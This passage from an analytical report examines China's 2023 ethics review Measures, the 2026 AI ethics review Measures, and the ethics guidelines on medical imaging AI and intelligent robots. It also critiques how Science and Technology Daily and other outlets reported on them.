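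5. The company sends the application and the committee's opinion to the provincial department or the responsible ministry, which appoints five experts. Four of them must agree, and the company can expect an answer within another 30 days.
6. The committee gives its final approval. Development can start, and the company registers the project within 30 days.
7. The committee checks the project at least every six months, and the company reports on it every year by 31 March. If the team later wants the model to send users private messages, the leader must tell the committee. A major rise in risk would mean a new review and a new expert re-review.

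The two reviews should take about 60 days, not counting document preparation or any extension. The third step matters most because the company's own committee decides whether the model is on the list. If it wrongly decides that the model is not, no outside expert will see the project unless someone complains or an official notices it. Zhou and colleagues consider finding listed projects one of the hardest parts of the system. They call it unrealistic to rely on voluntary reports, since researchers may avoid review and institutions may report late or not at all.

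Timing also makes AI hard to review, because a committee reviews a plan, but a team may discover only after training that its model is unusually persuasive. The duty to report changes in risk might then bring the model back to the committee, but only if the team tests for persuasiveness and recognises the risk.

### Li Linxu's report of October 2023

Science and Technology Daily's English edition published its report online two days after MOST published the Measures, and the same text appeared on the print edition's Policy page on 12 October. *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D* (Li, 2023) covers the Measures in twelve one-sentence paragraphs. The only person Li cites is an unnamed MOST official, who says the Measures set common procedures, standards and conditions for all fields.

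Most of what Li reports is correct, including the ten issuing bodies, the starting date, the first three kinds of research that need review, and the rule that international projects must pass review in every partner's country. Li's article is also more practical than the 2022 column because it covers domestic research and the duty to form committees.

The figure of "56 measures" is a mistake. The document has 56 articles, several of which do not regulate research. Article 55, for instance, makes MOST responsible for interpreting the text, and Article 56 gives the starting date. The error is small, but it makes the document sound like a package of 56 separate policies.

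Li's sentence on committees keeps both conditions from the Chinese text but is ambiguous. It says that entities engaged in life sciences, medical science, AI and other activities "that involve ethically sensitive areas" must establish a committee, which a reader could easily take to mean that all AI research is sensitive. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang, 2023), a China Daily report also from 10 October, says more clearly that institutions in these fields need a committee "if" their research is ethically sensitive.

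The most misleading passage is at the end, where Li writes that a list of higher-risk activities "will be established" and that MOST will release it. This closely follows Article 25, which calls for a list system, but the list was attached to the Measures. Foreign companies and universities reading Li's report would think they had to wait for the list, when they could already have checked their projects against its seven entries. China Daily, by contrast, reported that the Measures specified activities needing a "second ethics review".

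As a result, Li's readers learn nothing about systems that sway public opinion or about highly autonomous decision systems. AI appears only in the sentence on committees, and the photograph shows researchers working with biological samples. Li also leaves out the size of committees, voting, time limits, follow-up, registration, penalties and the exemption. A short news item cannot include all of these, but it could have included one sentence on the annex, which would have been more informative for foreign AI researchers than the figure of 56.

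Li may have worked from the articles without opening the annex, and nothing suggests a deliberate omission. Searches found no Chinese-language report by the newspaper on either the April draft or the October text, but the archive has gaps, and the newspaper may well have explained the list to its Chinese readers.

### Scholars on review in practice

Zhou and colleagues view the Measures mostly favourably. They praise the list as innovative and flexible, and say expert re-review shifts judgement from the institutions themselves to experts and the public. They are right about the experts, but the public has no vote and no right to see the registered projects. Its clearest power under the Measures is to file a complaint.

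The same authors say that funders set tight application deadlines, so many committees stamp the paperwork without examining the project, and some never examine it after the grant arrives. Most research bodies and companies in AI and similar fields have no committee, they say, and some avoid forming one even though they know they should. The authors give no figures for this. They propose regional committees for small institutions, more training, and detailed procedures so that panels in different provinces judge projects consistently. Sichuan had begun to recruit a pool of experts for re-review, and the authors report similar work in Beijing, Shanghai and other places. They also want panels to be able to approve projects conditionally, which the Measures do not allow.

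The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University also finds that review is often an empty formality, but disagrees about the cause. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), Zhao argues that nobody has settled what ethics review of AI is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure unclear. Ethical norms are not binding law, so in Zhao's view a committee can only judge whether a project is reasonable, and will fail if it tries to act as a general safety regulator.

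Zhao proposes narrowing the scope of ethics review and giving its results more influence. Review would apply to new uses of AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and the work of large technology companies that act as gatekeepers. Zhao would also separate general ethics committees from ethics review committees, and require review committees only for sensitive research. The Measures blur this distinction by putting "review" in brackets in the committee's name. Officials would use the review findings and a security assessment to decide what controls a project needs.

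This last proposal is the most promising, because a committee has more reason to examine a project carefully if someone will act on its findings. Under the narrower scope, though, a small company could build a harmful system from familiar technology and escape review unless someone recognised the danger in advance. Zhao would also still need to define "sensitive", a word the Measures leave undefined.

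More training would not solve that problem, but it is still needed. In *AI与伦理* (Zhang, 2026), a China Science Daily article on medical AI, the ethicist Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University says that committees still vary widely in their ability to review research. Liu wants every committee to include specialists in the technology under review, or at least to hire independent advisers. The Measures require advisers from the relevant field only in emergency reviews and let committees decide whether to use them in ordinary ones.

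## Coverage of the AI ethics rules and guidelines of 2026

The 2026 AI Measures, which MIIT led, gave AI researchers in China new rules on ethics review. Researchers also received new advice on particular fields that year, in ethics guidelines (伦理指引) that subcommittees of the national ethics committee write and MOST publishes. Science and Technology Daily reported the Measures briefly in its English edition, while its reporter Liu Yin wrote long Chinese articles about two of the guidelines.

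### From the draft to the final Measures

MIIT published a draft for comment in August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the draft, lists eleven bodies as its authors, including MOST, the central bank and the internet regulator. Ten bodies issued the final text, which replaced "management" with "review" in the title. They adopted it on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and MIIT announced it two weeks later. The Measures took effect on the day of issue, so AI developers had far less notice than the eight weeks organisations had in 2023.

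MIIT and other departments are responsible for AI ethics governance, and MIIT leads in interpreting the Measures. MOST still coordinates ethics supervision across all fields of science, and the two ministries jointly maintain the list of AI work that needs expert re-review.

The draft required every organisation "with the necessary prerequisites" to have a committee, which might have let a company avoid the duty by claiming it lacked staff or money. The final text refers instead to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, so the duty again depends on whether the research is ethically sensitive. English summaries tend to omit this condition. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* leaves it out, and the commentary that Geopolitechs published with its translation describes the duty as applying to every organisation developing AI.

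Another change loosens the rules. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final text, in Geopolitechs' translation, requires them to assess only the risks of the expected application. A team building a voice-cloning tool for film dubbing would have to consider the risks of dubbing, but perhaps not the risk that fraudsters would use the tool to imitate someone's relatives. A committee can still ask about misuse.

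### What reviewers must examine

The 2023 Measures require committees to check that algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. The 2026 AI Measures add more points to check, grouped under six headings.

| Heading | What reviewers ask | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | Does the project have scientific and social value, and do the benefits justify the risks? | Moved from last place to first |
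| Fairness and justice | Are the criteria for choosing training data reasonable, and does the team prevent bias, discrimination and algorithmic exploitation? | The draft asked for complete and diverse data |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference, and can users intervene in its operation? | Little change |
| Transparency and explainability | Does the team reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks? | The draft asked for "timely" disclosure |
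| Accountability and traceability | Do logs record each stage of the work, and are the staff qualified? | The draft also wanted records that would identify who was responsible for a fault |
| Privacy protection | Does the team protect private data from collection through to use? | New as a separate heading |

Some of the smaller differences may come from the translators. The headings set no thresholds, so two committees could still reach opposite decisions on the same model. But a reviewer can ask to see a log or an emergency plan, which is easier than judging whether an algorithm is "just". The committee must also include experts in AI technology and its applications.

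### Service centres and outside checks

Under the 2023 Measures, an organisation without a committee had to find another organisation willing to review its work. Provincial authorities and ministries can now arrange for specialised service centres with full-time staff. A centre can review projects for a company that has no committee, or whose committee is not able to review them adequately. The centres could help with the shortage of committees at AI companies that Zhou and colleagues described in 2024.

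The authorities may also delegate expert re-review to a centre. The draft did not stop a centre from approving a project and then re-reviewing its own decision, but the final text forbids this. However, it does not forbid a centre to advise a company on an application and then review that application, and a centre that depends on commissions has a reason to please its clients. Applicants have three working days to appeal, and appeals still go to whoever made the decision.

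The new list for expert re-review takes three entries from the 2023 list: human-machine systems, systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems. Article 26 also keeps the exemption for work whose ethics the state already checks, for example through registration. It now names recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, which removes some of the earlier doubt about whether AI companies could use the exemption. Many systems that can sway public opinion fall into these three areas, so outside experts may review few of them. Ethical oversight of these systems then depends largely on how closely officials examine an algorithm's ethics when they register it, and the Measures set no standard for that.

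The draft cited only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology for penalties. The final text adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, under which private companies can face fines. But these laws mainly punish failures to protect data and networks, so a company that protects its data but skips the ethics review may face little risk of penalty under them.

### The pilot programme

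In May 2026, MIIT began a pilot programme for AI ethics review in the provinces that have national pilot zones for the AI industry. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as reasons for the programme. The provinces are to write more detailed rules, help organisations form committees, carry out reviews and turn what they learn into technical standards. MIIT also plans a national network to monitor ethical risks, along with training materials and regular ethics classes.

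Xinhua's Chinese report says the programme is meant to put the Measures into practice in some cities first. One of its tasks is to "explore" building service centres. The Measures had been in force for weeks by then, so a small company without a committee may have had no centre to go to for help.

On 26 August MIIT said at a government press conference that it was organising AI ethics review and services in several cities. 成都商报, a Chengdu newspaper, names the speaker as Vice-Minister Xin Guobin. Beijing News does not name the cities or give the number of projects reviewed or refused. It reports that China has developed nearly 200 key AI standards, but this figure covers AI in general, not just ethics.

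### The newspaper's report on the Measures

The English edition printed its report on 18 April, fifteen days after the announcement. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, calls the Measures a "guideline" that "recommends" a review. "Guideline" probably comes from the state news agency Xinhua, which used it in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) on the day of the announcement. Both words make a compulsory procedure sound like advice, and they make the Measures hard to tell apart from MOST's ethics guidelines, which are advisory.

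Yao names four of the six headings, leaving out transparency and accountability. The article cites one person, Wei Yiming, identified only as an expert in industry and information technology. Wei says the document fills gaps and suits the rapid development of AI. Wei also wants companies and universities to develop "hard tech" for ethics, such as tools that explain a model's decisions or detect deepfakes.

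The report lists the problems of AI companies as weak technical means, incomplete standards and too few governance tools. More engineering could solve all of these. Yao does not raise a different kind of problem, which is a company's interest in approving its own product. Yao also does not mention the service centres, the list for expert re-review or the penalties. A foreign company reading the article would learn that China wants trustworthy AI, but not that some projects need a second approval before they can go ahead.

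Yao gives more space to the chapter on promotion, which covers standards, services, innovation, publicity and training. One article in that chapter calls for guiding the mass media to publicise AI ethics and educate people about it, so newspapers have a role in the policy.

Limited searches found no report by the newspaper on the August 2025 draft or the pilot programme, though it may have published some, particularly in Chinese.

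### Liu Yin on AI in medical imaging

On 27 August 2026 MOST published a guideline on research into AI that reads medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. The national committee's medical ethics subcommittee wrote it. Its six principles are human wellbeing, fairness, respect for people's agency, privacy and data security, safety and control, and transparency. Liu Yin covered the guideline the same day in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (2026) and in a shorter item for the newspaper's WeChat account.

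Liu calls informed consent the core of ethics review. The guideline also sets out when researchers may do without it, but Liu does not list these exceptions. They matter in this field because many projects use old scans from hospital archives, and the patients may be hard to trace.

Patients who agree to the use of their data must have a way to withdraw. Researchers must also anonymize the data irreversibly. These requirements can conflict, because a team that cannot link a scan to its patient cannot find it to remove it. Liu does not address this conflict or explain what happens to a model already trained on the scan when a patient withdraws.

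Synthetic data are computer-generated images that researchers can use when they have too few real scans. The long article says only that researchers should use them with care, while the WeChat item gives specific rules. It says researchers must not mix synthetic images with real patients' data without saying so, or use them to exaggerate a model's performance or evade ethics review. They should also watch for false details that the generating software has added, because a model trained on false signs of disease could learn to look for them in real patients.

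To limit bias, researchers should look for it when collecting and labeling data and when training and evaluating the model. They should also repeat their tests on different machines, in different hospitals and with different groups of patients. The software must reach an "appropriate" level of sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Liu gives no figures for either, and a suitable level would differ between a screening test and a final diagnosis.

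The WeChat item adds that ethics reviewers should track a model's performance after hospitals adopt it. Accuracy can drift when a hospital buys new scanners or treats different patients, even if the software has not changed. This extends ethics review well past the research stage, but a developer's committee would need error reports from the hospitals to track performance. The long article mentions continuous monitoring only as a task for developers.

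### Liu Yin on intelligent robots

The AI ethics subcommittee wrote the robot guideline, which MOST published on 30 November 2026. Liu's report that evening, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), begins with Gong Ke, a subcommittee member. Gong explains that robots need their own rules because a program can often undo a wrong decision, but a robot may already have carried it out in the physical world.

The guideline requires that people be able to supervise a robot, take over from it, and pause or stop it. Li Tao of Nankai University says in Liu's article that supervision must mean a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. This requires more than a stop button, because a supervisor who does not understand what the robot is doing may press it too late. A robot that is lifting a patient also needs a safe way to stop.

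Robots must also carry an easily recognisable label. Developers must not hide that a robot is a machine or make it imitate a person so closely that people mistake it for one. Gao Xuesong, a researcher at a computing laboratory, argues that people can decide how to deal with a robot only if they know it is a robot.

Robots that serve children, older people or disabled people, or that interact with users emotionally, must meet extra requirements. Developers have to assess whether users may become attached and find it hard to leave, and must provide a way to end the relationship. They must not set longer use or stronger attachment as an optimisation goal. This ban is the most concrete rule in either guideline, because a reviewer can ask which metrics the developers used in training and product tests. It is also fairly easy to get round, since a company that optimises a companion robot for subscription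 renewals could produce the same attachment without naming it as a goal.

Developers must reassess the risks after a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting, and return to the ethics committee if necessary. This works well for robots that change through separate updates, but a robot that keeps learning in someone's home may change gradually, with no obvious moment for a new assessment. The guideline partly addresses this by requiring developers of such robots to keep the robots' behaviour within what people can supervise and to specify when a person must confirm a decision, according to Xinhua's report, which follows the guideline's text more closely than Liu's.

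### How the two articles are made

Liu's two articles have much the same structure. The first opens with Zhang Jun, a radiologist at a Shanghai hospital, who says that ethics governance in medical imaging has moved from advocating principles to detailed guidance. In the second, Gong says almost the same about robots. Both articles then say the guideline is based on balancing innovation and ethical safety, go through its contents, and close with a subcommittee member's list of what everyone should do. In the imaging article, that member is Wang Guoyu, whom Liu cites more than anyone else. Wang and Gong both ask committees to apply "professional, prudent" (专业、审慎) standards and researchers to hold the ethical bottom line (筑牢伦理底线). Liu may have modelled the later article on the earlier one, or both may draw on similar official material.

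The move towards detail began before 2026. MOST issued guidelines on brain-computer interfaces and on mixing human and animal cells in a February 2024 notice, and it has published another on virtual reality. The imaging and robot guidelines extend this series to two more fields.

Liu cites six experts across the two articles. None of them criticises the guidelines, and two sit on the subcommittees that wrote them. Nobody speaks for patients, robot makers, or the older and disabled people whom the robot guideline is supposed to protect. Liu could usefully have asked a robot maker what the rule on attachment would change in its products, or a hospital who would pay for tracking a model's accuracy. Liu did report criticism in another article published the same day as the robot article, on the new learned society for science ethics, which includes Jiang Xiaojuan's complaint that the field lacks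 action and concrete standards.

Liu also does not explain whether the guidelines are binding. The robot article uses words such as "requires" and "red line", which suggest that they are. People's Daily reports in its first sentence that the subcommittee's document is for research institutions and researchers to use as a reference (参考使用). MOST's notice of February 2024 has the same phrase. The imaging guideline belongs to the same series and presumably has the same status. Neither of Liu's articles mentions a penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

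The guidelines may still have some practical force. A committee can refuse a project under the binding Measures, and it could use a guideline to decide what counts as fair or controllable. Some of the advice also overlaps with existing law, especially on personal data. A highly autonomous robot for dangerous settings would probably need expert re-review under the 2026 AI Measures, whatever the guideline's status. Neither article mentions those Measures, so a robot developer could read the advice in Liu's report without learning about the procedure that can stop the project.

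### The view from China Science Daily

The guidelines rely on committees to make difficult technical judgements. Liu Junrong, the Guangzhou ethicist, doubts that all committees can make them, and told China Science Daily that committees differ widely in competence. The remarks appeared in Zhang's article on 1 August, almost four weeks before the imaging guideline, so they are not a response to it. Liu Junrong also supports ethics review, calling ethics a navigator for technology rather than a brake.

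The ethicist is also concerned about conduct after approval. Researchers have to follow the approved plan and consent form in practice, and developers need to put patients' interests ahead of profit.

Liu Junrong is also cautious about mutual recognition, in which one institution accepts another's ethics review. This saves time, but a leading hospital may be able to manage risks that a weaker one cannot, even when both have the same official grade. Liu would let hospitals accept each other's reviews directly for low-risk observational studies. For risky, invasive treatments, each hospital would still carry out at least a simplified review, for example by two committee members. The 2026 AI Measures allow mutual recognition in joint projects "based on actual circumstances" but give no such criteria. An imaging model could therefore pass review at a hospital with excellent radiologists and then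 be used at one where nobody is likely to notice its mistakes.

In the same article, Liu Yao, who manages research at a hospital in Hefei, suggests using AI to check applications before reviewers see them. The AI could catch inconsistencies, such as a research plan that lists 20 participants when the consent form lists 200. Reviewers would then have more time for the ethical questions, which Liu Yao wants to leave to people. Zhang Daqing, another contributor and a historian of medicine at Peking University, warns that older people and others with little digital experience are excluded from making the rules for medical AI and from holding anyone to account under them.
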